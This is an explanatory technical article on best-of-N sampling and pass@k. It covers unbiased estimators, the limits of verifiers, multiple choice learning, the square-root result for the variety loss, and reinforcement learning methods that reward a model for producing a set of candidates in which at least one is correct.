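# Training models to generate candidates for a selector to choose from

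## Generating many answers and choosing one

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software running it samples one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Many AI systems use this variation by running the model, called the generator, several times on one prompt. Each answer is a candidate, and something else, called the selector, picks the one the user gets. Programming is the clearest example, because a computer can run each candidate and test whether it works.

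### One problem through the pipeline

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. In one problem, the model has to write a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions in a list of whole numbers. The prompt contains the function's name, that description and three examples. In one example, the function should return 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions.

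Suppose the generator independently writes ten versions of the function. Some are right, but one might count positions from one by mistake, and another might add up the even numbers. A separate program then runs every version against the problem's unit tests, which are inputs paired with the correct outputs. The system returns a version that passed all the tests and discards the rest. If none passed, there is no reason to trust any of them.

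Chen and colleagues estimate that a single sample from the largest Codex model passes on this problem with probability p = 0.17. The probability that ten independent samples all fail is 0.83^10, or about 0.16, so drawing ten samples and checking them with a test suite raises the chance of a passing answer from 17% to about 84%.

### Measuring a set of answers

Two measures follow from this. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over prompts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct, which for one prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k, again averaged over prompts. Chen and colleagues give p for three HumanEval problems, and the formula supplies the rest:

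| Problem | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number in a list | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Undo a cyclic shift of letters in groups of three | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average (pass@k) | 36% | 63% | 80% |

The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Putting the average p of 0.36 into the formula would give 99% at ten samples, when the true figure is 63%. Extra samples add almost nothing on the easy problem, so nearly all the improvement comes from the hard one. At large k, the measure therefore mostly reflects whether the generator has an appreciable chance of producing a right answer on the prompts it usually fails.

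In practice nobody knows p. An experimenter draws n samples, counts the c correct ones, and might be tempted to put c/n in place of p. Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is biased; for k above one it comes out too low on average. Their replacement, which is unbiased, is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of those contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The tempting formula gives 0.67. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, have a short proof that the replacement works: every subset of k samples is itself a fair draw of k independent samples, so the share of subsets that contain a correct answer has the right average. They also prove that no unbiased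 estimate exists when n is smaller than k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to measure k up to 100, and recent work such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses their estimator.

Pass@k counts a prompt as solved if any candidate is right, but a real system still has to find the right one. In best-of-N, the system draws N samples and uses the one scored highest by a verifier, which here means any selector that judges candidates one at a time. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* that best-of-N with a perfect verifier is the same as pass@N. With an imperfect verifier, best-of-N can score much lower. They tested Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. At least one of 32 samples was right on 60.0% of the problems, but best-of-32 returned a right answer on only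 26.8%, so the verifier chose a wrong answer on more than half of the problems where a right one was available.

### What different selectors can detect

Exact checkers give a definite yes or no, but the most common kind, unit tests, check only the inputs they contain. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) took 50 problems per dataset that a model had solved according to the tests, and read one passing program for each. On HumanEval 30% of those programs were wrong, and on APPS, a larger collection, 60% were. For their own dataset they generated many more tests, about 200 per problem, which reduced the rate to 4%, although 46% of passing programs were still either wrong or too slow. Sampling more candidates makes the problem worse, since each one is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

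Proof checkers do not have this gap. Lean, a language for formal mathematics, lets a computer verify every step of a proof, so a generator can keep trying until a proof passes. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) used agents of this kind to resolve 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. But Lean cannot detect when a formal statement differs from the one people had in mind. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, the programmer Dan Abramov (2026) describes having a model prove a 50-year-old conjecture of John Conway's. He writes that a computer checked the proof, but people who knew both Lean and the field had to read the statement and judge whether it was the right one.

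A learned verifier is a model that predicts whether a candidate is good. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained one for school mathematics in 2021. Such verifiers can work where no exact check exists, such as for proofs written in ordinary prose. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) has three versions of a model grade each finalist proof 16 times apiece, then submits the proof with the highest average across the 48 grades. Learned verifiers can also save money when an exact check is expensive. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) combines cheap learned scores with an expensive exact check, which for code means running the full hidden test suite. But a learned score is a prediction, so a fluent wrong answer can outscore a clumsy right one. How much this matters depends on the verifier. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) compared two learned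 selectors for the same small generator on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. When choosing among 16 candidates, one selector reached 35.6% accuracy and the other 46.2%.

Majority voting needs no judge, because the system draws several samples and uses the most frequent final answer. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and each wrong answer only a percent or two, a vote over enough samples will almost always find the right one. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it, though a verifier could still pick the right one. Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Numbers are easy to compare, but *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) notes that programs are not, and the system it describes has the model judge its own candidates instead.

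The remaining option is to have a person choose. A person can notice that an answer solves the wrong problem or has a fault that no test covers, but people are slow. To evaluate a model that wrote descriptions of code, for which no automatic test existed, Chen and colleagues graded 1,640 samples by hand, stopping at ten per problem because of the time it took. They also warned that Codex could suggest code that looks correct but isn't, which is a particular danger for novices. A person choosing among many candidates could be misled by the most convincing of the wrong ones.

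### From reranked parses to a programming olympiad

Language researchers were choosing among machine-generated candidates well before they had models like these. *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking* (Charniak and Johnson, 2005) applied the approach to parsing, the task of finding a sentence's grammatical structure. A parser listed its 50 most probable structures for each sentence, and a second model, the reranker, scored them using more than a million features. The parser's own first choices had an f-score, a measure of overlap with the correct structure that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.897. The reranker's choices raised it to 0.910, while perfect choices from the same lists would have reached 0.968. The reranker therefore achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement, the same kind of shortfall that Chow and colleagues' experiment showed two decades later.

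When the candidates were programs, the selector could run them. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode (a program's steps in plain English) into C++. A model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, and a search tried combinations in order of probability, compiling each one and running it on a few public tests. The result counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests. The most probable program succeeded about 25% of the time, and allowing up to 100 trials raised this to 44.7%.

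Codex dropped the line-by-line search and sampled whole functions. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the selector picked the sample to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when the selector picked one that passed the unit tests. The 77.5% figure depends on selecting with the same tests that defined success, which few users would have.

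AlphaCode, a DeepMind system by Li and colleagues, writes programs for programming contests, where an entrant sees a few example tests and has a limited number of submissions. It drew up to a million programs per problem and removed about 99% of them for failing the example tests. It ran the rest on inputs generated by another model, grouped programs that behaved alike, and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. Picking from the largest groups first, which is a majority vote on behaviour, worked best. The researchers suggest this may be because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave the same. The best version solved 21.0% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples per problem and 34.2% with a million.

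A system with the same design outscored the top human contestant at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes the NVIDIA system, which ran during the contest but outside the official rankings, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. In each of the first four rounds, it generated 200 programs per problem, submitted ten chosen to differ from one another, and added the resulting scores to the next round's prompt. In the fifth, it generated 1,000, ran them all on test inputs that the model had helped to write, and submitted the ten that ranked highest. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The top contestant, Xu Qiwen (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026), scored 498.27.

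In that system, Ficek and colleagues accepted worse single answers in exchange for more candidates. To produce so many programs in the time allowed, they ran a compressed version of their model that was 3.7 times as fast. On the previous year's problems, its single-sample score was 52.8%, against 59.4% for the uncompressed version.

### What training rewards

Training usually makes no such exchange. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to raise the probability of example answers. It maximises the average of log π(y|x) over these examples, where π(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y given prompt x. Codex-S is a version of Codex fine-tuned in this way.

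A policy gradient needs no example answers. The model samples its own answers, each receives a reward r, and the update follows the average of r × ∇ log π(y|x), where ∇ denotes the direction of change in the model's parameters that most increases the expression after it. Answers with high rewards become more likely relative to the others. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies r. Ficek and colleagues trained a smaller model this way. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, and an attempt earned 1 for full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. Their method compares attempts at the same problem with each other, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which all 16 succeed or all 16 fail.

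When the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward on a prompt is p, the probability that a single sample is correct. Ordinary RLVR therefore optimizes pass@1, even when it draws 16 samples per prompt, because it rewards each sample separately. Walder and Karkhanis object to this because the system using the model may need only one good answer in the set.

The generator with the best pass@1 can have a much lower pass@10 than another. Suppose one method solves 60% of a family of problems and another solves the other 40%, with nothing in the prompt to tell them apart. A generator that always uses the first method has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 60%, because all ten attempts fail on the same problems. One that picks a method by coin flip has a pass@1 of 50% but a pass@10 of 99.9%. Rewarding each answer alone favours the first generator, but the second is better for a system with a good test suite.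 The same problem arose before large language models in multiple choice learning, which trains several predictors of which only one has to be right. Codex shows a mild form of it. For one mid-sized version, the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

Li and colleagues observed in 2022 that supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to cover every solution in its training data, although a contest entrant needs only one that works. They changed the objective so that the model could ignore solutions it found improbable and concentrate on the others. The share of problems solved rose from 10.6% to 12.4% with 1,000 samples, and from 23.2% to 24.2% with a million. Chow and colleagues address a similar mismatch between training and use in the opposite way. They argue that if a model will get several attempts, it may be better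 to train it to explore different strategies than to repeat its best guess. The better approach depends on how many candidates the system will draw and how good the selector is, and a developer has to make assumptions about both before training begins.

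## The best set of guesses when only one has to be right

Suppose the developer knows that the system will draw k candidates, and that the selector is perfect, so one right answer among the k is enough. The best way to generate candidates then depends on how sure the generator can be of the answer. Take a prompt with a few plausible answers, exactly one of them correct. Let b_i be the probability that answer i is correct given everything the model can tell from the prompt, so that answer i is right on a fraction b_i of the prompts that look like this one to the model. Let q_i be the probability that the generator samples answer i, which does not have to equal b_i.

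### Dividing probability among the answers

As with p earlier, answer i turns up at least once among k independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − q_i)^k. Weighting this by b_i and adding over the answers gives the chance that the candidates include the correct one:

pass@k = Σ b_i (1 − (1 − q_i)^k)

The ideal generator makes this sum as large as possible, subject to the q_i adding up to 1. A small increase in q_i raises the sum at the rate k × b_i(1 − q_i)^(k−1). If two answers in use had different rates, moving a little probability towards the one with the higher rate would raise pass@k. At the optimum, then, every answer that the generator uses satisfies

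b_i (1 − q_i)^(k−1) = c

with the same constant c. An answer with b_i below c gets no probability at all. When k = 1, the rate is simply b_i however large q_i already is, so the generator should always give the likeliest answer. With more samples, the returns diminish: the more often the generator gives an answer, the likelier it is that another sample has already supplied it.

Suppose three answers have beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For k = 2, the condition 0.6(1 − q_1) = 0.3(1 − q_2) gives the first two answers probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Both sides then equal the constant, 0.2, which is greater than the third answer's belief of 0.1, so the third answer gets zero probability. Its probability is still zero at k = 3, though only narrowly, becomes positive at k = 4, and is almost a quarter by k = 8.

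| Sampling probabilities | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (best for k = 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.667, 0.333, 0 (best for k = 2) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.411, 0.350, 0.239 (best for k = 8) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (equal to the beliefs) | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The generator that is best for eight samples almost always includes the right answer among them, but each sample is right only 38% of the time, compared with 60% for a generator that always gives its best guess. At k = 8, sampling answers in proportion to belief misses the right answer 6% of the time, twice as often as the best generator (3%). Most of these failures happen when the third answer is right, because each sample has only a 10% chance of being that answer and all eight miss it 43% of the time. As k grows, the ideal probabilities approach one third each.

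Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, analyse the same sum for language models and also conclude that the more samples the system will draw, the less probability the ideal model puts on its most likely answer.

### When pass@1 and pass@k conflict

None of this applies if the model can learn which answer is correct, because it can then give that answer every time, making p and every pass@k equal to 1. Even when p cannot reach 1, whatever maximises p on a single prompt also maximises pass@k for every k, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p. Pass@1 and pass@k conflict in the example with three answers because its beliefs describe many prompts that the model cannot tell apart. Sampling the third answer more often raises p on the prompts where that answer is right and lowers it on the others.

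Likewise, nothing in the prompt showed the two generators in the earlier example which of the two solution methods would work. A model that could predict this would beat both generators at every k, so a trade-off can exist only if something prevents the model from making that prediction.

Uncertainty about the answer is one such obstacle, and limited capacity is another. In *Multiple Choice Learning*, Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli (2012) worked with image models that had to be simple enough to run quickly. They argued that such a model might never get the right output in a single prediction, however much data it was trained on, and that this was a reason to let it make several.

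Shared parameters can have the same effect even when the model can tell its prompts apart, because an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat et al., 2026) shows that the gradients of pass@1 and pass@k point the same way on each prompt but may point in different directions when averaged over prompts.

Sampling temperature is the simplest case of a shared setting, since one temperature usually applies to every prompt. As the Codex results showed, the best temperature can be much higher for a hundred samples than for one. Yet for any single problem, the best temperature is the same for every number of samples, as Slocum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They attribute the higher shared temperature to differences in difficulty between problems, rather than to a benefit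 from variety in a large set of samples. With many samples, the system will solve the easy problems anyway, so a temperature that raises p on the hard problems can be better overall even if it lowers p on the easy ones.

Their measurements on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fit this. Raising a small model's temperature from 1 to 1.1 reduced its single-sample accuracy on the easy problems from 34.2% to 26.4%, but with 128 samples the drop was only 0.3 percentage points. On the hard problems, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.2 points with one sample but raised it by 5.3 points with 128.

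More samples do not always favour a higher temperature, though. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) constructs an example in each direction, with temperature on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first, as the temperature rises, p falls from 0.60 to 0.30 on the easy half of the prompts and rises from 0.25 to 0.40 on the hard half. The best temperature is 0 for one or two samples, 0.32 for three and 0.67 for ten. In the second, p falls from 0.7 to 0.1 on a fifth of the prompts and rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on the rest. The best temperature is 1 for a single sample but 0.72 for three, because at high temperatures the formerly easy prompts have become the hard ones. In both examples, extra samples move the best temperature towards the values that suit the prompts with the lowest p. Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if each pass@k curve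 has a single peak and raising the temperature always helps low-p prompts proportionally more (or hurts them less). Whether real models meet those conditions is untested.

The last obstacle is that training stops before it reaches the optimum, so optimising the intended metric does not always give the best score on it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared Walder and Karkhanis's method, set to optimise pass@16, with a method that optimises a mixture of pass@k over many values of k. The mixture method ended with a higher pass@16. It also ended with a higher pass@1 than ordinary training on pass@1.

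### Multiple choice learning

Independent samples often repeat each other. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, 30% to 40% of the solutions in a set of 128 repeated earlier ones. Coordinating the samples would avoid this. In the example above with k = 2, one candidate could always be the first answer and the other always the second, for a success rate of 0.9 instead of 0.7. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) gives the general limit for one problem. If each sample on its own is right with probability p, coordinating k samples can raise the chance of at least one success to at most min(kp, 1). When p = 1/k, coordinated samples could therefore succeed every time, while independent ones succeed about 63% of the time for large k.

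Multiple choice learning achieves coordination by training M separate predictors that each contribute one answer. Guzman-Rivera and colleagues had in mind photo-editing tools that offer a user several cut-outs of an object, and systems that pass a list of candidates to a reranker, as Charniak and Johnson's parser did. Developers of such systems usually trained a model to give one best output and then extracted several from it. Guzman-Rivera and colleagues instead trained the whole set on the loss

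L = min over m of ℓ(y, ŷ_m)

where y is the correct output, ŷ_m is the output of predictor m, and ℓ measures the error. Only the best of the M predictions counts, so the others cost nothing however wrong they are. If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, minimising L maximises the chance that at least one predictor is right. That is the same goal as pass@k, with M fixed predictors in place of k independent draws.

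The training procedure alternates between two steps, much like k-means clustering. It assigns each training example to the predictor with the lowest loss on it, then retrains each predictor on the examples assigned to it. A predictor that starts out slightly better on one kind of image receives more of those images and improves on them further. The experiments used 166 photographs, and the task was to separate the foreground from the background. One of six predictors learned to mark anything leaf-like as foreground. On one photograph it mislabelled 78% of the image, while another predictor mislabelled only 2%. Taking the several most probable outputs of a single conventional model helped very little, because they were nearly identical.

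*Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2016) adapted the method to neural networks. For each example, only the network with the lowest loss is updated, so all the networks can train together. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, training four networks this way split most of the classes among them, though no classes had been assigned in advance. When more than one network learned from each picture, the networks specialised less, and the chance that at least one was right fell.

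Models trained this way can divide the classes among themselves almost completely. In *Confident Multiple Choice Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2017) trained five such networks on the same pictures and measured each one's accuracy by class. One network recognised 99.9% of the birds and nothing from the other nine classes. Another recognised 94% to 96% of the airplanes, automobiles and cats, and nothing from the other seven. Each class had exactly one network that could recognise it. Averaged over the classes, at least one network was right on about 97% of pictures, but a network picked at random would be right on only 19%. By comparison, five networks that each trained on every picture were individually right about 84% of the time.

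A set like this depends heavily on its selector, and the networks' own confidence is little help. Training never penalises the bird network for what it predicts on a picture of a truck, so it can be confidently wrong there. Lee, Hwang and colleagues reduced the problem by training each network towards equal probabilities on pictures assigned to the others. *Auxiliary Class Based Multiple Choice Learning* (Kim, Jung and Park, 2021) adds an extra class for pictures outside a network's specialty. The method can also fail in the opposite way, when the predictors become alike instead of specialising. One remedy, noted in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024), is to let every predictor learn a little from every example.

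### The square root in the variety loss

A language model produces all the candidates with one set of parameters. It has no separate members to specialise, so the variety has to come from its probabilities, as in the example with three answers. Researchers who predict the movements of cars and pedestrians use a loss that suits a single model like this. The model draws N possible paths, and the "variety loss" is the distance between the path actually taken and the closest of the N.

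In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) prove that a model trained this way does not learn the true distribution of paths. If N is large enough, and the true probability density P_T is differentiable and zero outside a bounded range, the differentiable density that minimises the loss is approximately √P_T / C, where C makes the total probability 1. This density is flatter than P_T. If two regions of equal size have true probabilities of 90% and 10%, the model samples them about 75% and 25% of the time.

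The proof resembles the derivation for separate answers. It divides the range into narrow bins, where bin i has true probability t_i and model probability m_i. About N × m_i samples land in bin i, so the nearest one is typically at a distance proportional to 1/(N × m_i). The expected loss is then proportional to the sum of t_i/m_i. At the minimum, t_i/m_i² is the same in every bin, so m_i is proportional to the square root of t_i.

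Thiede and Brahma prove this in one dimension and state that it extends to any case where the expected distance to the nearest sample falls as 1/N. That condition is restrictive, because for ordinary distance in d dimensions this expected distance falls only as 1/N^(1/d). The same calculation then gives the power d/(d + 1) instead of 1/2. This is 2/3 in a plane and close to 1, meaning little distortion, when d is large. Results from quantisation theory, which studies how best to represent a distribution with a limited number of points, agree with this pattern. In one dimension, *Entropy Density and Mismatch in High-Rate Scalar Quantization with Renyi Entropy Constraint* (2011) gives the power 1/(1 + r) when the error is distance to the power r, which is 1/2 when r = 1. For squared distance in d dimensions, the power is d/(d + 2), as in the formula that Letzelter and colleagues use for multiple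 choice learning.

The experiments nevertheless support the square root in more cases than the proof covers. Thiede and Brahma were surprised to find that a power close to 1/2 minimised the loss for a ten-dimensional bell curve, even with small N. They also trained a model on highway traffic with N = 100 and found that a power of 2.00 best corrected its predicted positions, which is exactly what would undo a square root. The large-N formula may not apply to a hundred samples in that many dimensions. Results for pedestrians were less consistent. The best corrections were 2.50 and 1.63 for the first two time steps, and from the third step on the correction no longer worked. The pedestrian model had also trained on a second loss, which complicates the comparison.

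The square-root rule does not apply to mathematics or code, where a near miss is as wrong as any other answer. If three answers have estimated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right, the rule would sample them with probabilities 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 however many samples are drawn. The best sampling probabilities are actually 1, 0 and 0 for a single sample, and they approach one third each as the number of samples grows. Both here and where the rule does apply, how often the ideal generator gives an answer no longer matches how likely that answer is to be right.

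## Using pass@k as the reward

Nobody can set a language model's sampling probabilities by hand, as the example with three answers did. Training has to reach them through many small changes to the parameters, each following the gradient of the objective. For pass@1 on a single prompt, that gradient is ∇p. For pass@k, the chain rule gives

∇pass@k = ∇(1 − (1 − p)^k) = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p

This is the ordinary gradient times a weight that depends only on k and p. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that k − 1 other samples all fail, and it appears because improving one sample helps the set only when every other sample is wrong.

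Ordinary RLVR gives every prompt a weight of 1. With pass@8 as the reward, the weight is about 3.8 for a prompt that the model solves with probability p = 0.1, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 0.0000008 at p = 0.9. The weight falls below 1 at about p = 0.26, so training puts more weight than ordinary RLVR on prompts that the model solves less than about a quarter of the time, and less on the rest.

Changing how much each prompt counts is enough to produce variety. In the earlier example, the three answers had beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model currently gives them 90%, 5% and 5% of the time, ordinary training keeps favouring the first answer. For pass@8, the rates of improvement are almost zero for the first answer, 1.7 for the second and 0.56 for the third, so training moves probability away from the first answer, which the model already gives too often.

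### Estimating the gradient from samples

During training, p is unknown, so the gradient has to be estimated from samples. The simplest method draws k answers and gives all of them a reward of 1 if any is right. This gives the correct gradient on average, but it is very noisy, because when only one answer is right, the k − 1 wrong answers also get full reward.

Walder and Karkhanis reduce the noise by drawing n answers, where n is at least k, and averaging over every possible set of k. Their method, PKPO, needs only a count of the right answers, c:

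- a right answer gets k/n
- a wrong answer gets (k/n) × ρ, where ρ is the usual estimate of pass@(k − 1) from the other n − 1 answers

Suppose n = 4, k = 2 and one answer is right. The right answer gets 2/4 = 0.5. For each wrong answer, one of the other three is right, so ρ = 1/3 and the wrong answer gets 0.167. Counting the six possible pairs gives the same numbers. The right answer belongs to three successful pairs, or 3/6, and each wrong answer belongs to one, or 1/6.

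Giving credit to wrong answers has no effect of its own on average, although Walder and Karkhanis describe it as a way to encourage exploration. The average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the model's own samples is zero, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1. Subtracting a baseline, which is a number that does not depend on the sample, from a sample's reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

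With the other n − 1 answers held fixed, we can subtract (k/n) × ρ from an answer's credit, because this term depends only on the other answers. A wrong answer then gets zero credit, and a right one gets (k/n)(1 − ρ). Since 1 − ρ is an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)^(k−1) and there are n samples, the average update is k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p. This is the gradient of pass@k, so the estimator is unbiased, and removing the credit for wrong answers doesn't change the objective.

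Removing it reduces the noise. If all four answers are right, each gets 0.5 without a baseline, and the update raises the probability of the four answers the model happened to draw, although this does nothing to improve pass@2. With the baseline, all four get zero. To get this baseline, Walder and Karkhanis subtract the best reward among the other members of each set. They also tried subtracting the average reward of the other samples, but the set-by-set baseline had lower variance in a small test problem. Unusually, the set-by-set baseline never gives a sample a negative value. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose values average zero, to make training more stable.

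### When k equals the number of samples

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, draw exactly k answers, so there is only one set. An answer's advantage, the number that multiplies its gradient after any baseline is subtracted, is the best reward in the set minus the best reward among the other answers. It is above zero only if that answer has a higher reward than every other answer. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update is zero unless exactly one of the k answers is right.

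The chance of exactly one success is kp(1 − p)^(k−1), which is highest at p = 1/k. For k = 8 it is 39% at p = 1/8, but only 7% at p = 0.01 and 3% at p = 0.5, so most sets provide no training signal. Drawing more answers than k avoids much of this waste. If three of 16 answers are right, PKPO with k = 8 gives each of them an advantage of 0.13, whereas treating all 16 as one set gives them zero. But as k approaches n, the variance of PKPO rises because there are fewer sets to average over, with 12,870 sets of eight in 16 answers but only one set of 16.

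Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the set's average advantage from each member's advantage. If one answer in eight is right, the right answer then gets 7/8 and each wrong one gets −1/8, so the model also learns from wrong answers. The subtracted average depends on the sample itself, which biases the gradient. As a result, the method optimises the average result of the set with one answer left out, which is pass@(k − 1) for right-or-wrong rewards.

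They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on programming contest problems with k = 8. Compared with ordinary training, the unbiased method raised pass@10 on the test problems from 35.1% to 41.7% and pass@100 from 39.8% to 51.8%, though pass@1 fell. The biased method did at least as well when they combined it with PPO, a common form of policy gradient that limits the size of each update. Its pass@10 was 45.1% and its pass@100 was 56.3%, against 34.6% and 41.1% for ordinary PPO. Both methods gained more at k = 100 than at k = 10, despite training with k = 8, which suggests that a developer need not know the exact number of candidates in advance.

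The benefit depended on how hard the problems were for the model. On MATH, where a model of the same size already had a pass@4 of about 90% on the training problems, the methods differed little. On HARP, a harder collection, pass@k training again had a clear advantage in pass@4. An 8B model gained less than the 70B model on the programming problems, probably because it solved too few of them. Both results would be expected if the signal is densest near p = 1/k. Pass@k training also changed the model more slowly because so many sets produce no update, and ordinary training could sometimes reach a given pass@k in fewer steps.

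### Pass@k Training

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) adapts GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that compares answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Chen, Qin and colleagues applied the same normalisation to sets of k answers instead of single answers.

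Their first version divided the samples into separate sets, gave each set the reward of its best member, normalised the set rewards, and passed the result on to every member. This needed many samples. The second version drew random, overlapping sets from a smaller pool, and with 32 samples it roughly matched the pass@k that the first version needed 128 to reach. The third version replaces the random sets with an exact average over all possible ones. If R is the estimated pass@k and c of the n answers are right, the advantages are

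right answer: √((1 − R)/R)

wrong answer: −√((1 − R)/R) × c/(n − c)

In the example with four answers, one of them right, three of the six pairs succeed. Normalisation gives successful pairs +1 and failed pairs −1. All three pairs containing the right answer succeed, so its advantage is 1. Each wrong answer is in one successful pair and two failed ones, so its advantage is −0.33. PKPO gave the same wrong answers a positive reward before any baseline was applied, which confirms that we can infer little about what a method optimises from the sign of the credit.

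Chen, Qin and colleagues tested whether rewarding wrong answers might itself be useful. In otherwise ordinary training, they rewarded 10%, 30% or 50% of the wrong answers as if they were right. Pass@1 and pass@k both fell, and they fell further as the percentage rose.

Their main results come from Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, with two sizes of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model. All figures are percentages.

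| Training | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@k | 32B pass@1 | 32B pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Pass@1 | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

For the smaller model, pass@k training beat ordinary training even on pass@1, and a second stage of ordinary training raised pass@1 much further. The final score exceeded the 22.7% of Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But for the 32B model, the two stages together beat ordinary training by less than two percentage points on either pass@1 or pass@k.

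The results by puzzle type help explain the difference. On the cryptography puzzles, the 7B model's pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both stages. The 32B model reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone. Pass@k training seems to have helped the small model find a method that the large one could find without it, which is a real benefit but only when the model is stuck.

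The choice of k mattered less. Training on maze problems eventually reached high rewards with k = 4, 8 and 16, but larger values of k were slower because they produce smaller advantages. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made k = 8 faster than k = 4.

### Advantage shaping and surrogate rewards

Walder and Karkhanis differentiate pass@k, while Chen, Qin and colleagues change the advantages of an existing method, an approach called advantage shaping. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) proved in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that the two approaches are equivalent when the number of samples is large.

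Their argument covers any method whose update on a prompt has the form

a(p) × (average gradient of right answers) − b(p) × (average gradient of wrong answers)

where the gradient of an answer is ∇ log π(y|x), and a and b are weights that depend on the share of answers that are right. With many samples, the average gradient of the right answers approaches ∇p/p. The average for the wrong answers approaches −∇p/(1 − p), since their total probability is 1 − p. The update is therefore

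[a(p)/p + b(p)/(1 − p)] × ∇p

The expression in brackets is the derivative of some function F(p), and the method performs gradient ascent on F. Choosing advantages therefore implicitly chooses a surrogate reward F. Conversely, a developer can create a new training method by picking any differentiable F and multiplying the ordinary advantages by its derivative.

For GRPO, a and b both equal √(p(1 − p)), so F = 2 arcsin(√p). For the closed-form advantages of Chen, Qin and colleagues, F = (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k). This F increases with pass@k, so on any one prompt F and pass@k are both highest at p = 1. But the two objectives weight prompts differently. At k = 8, the exact pass@k gradient weights a prompt with p = 0.1 almost five million times as heavily as one with p = 0.9. With the closed-form advantages, the ratio is about a thousand.

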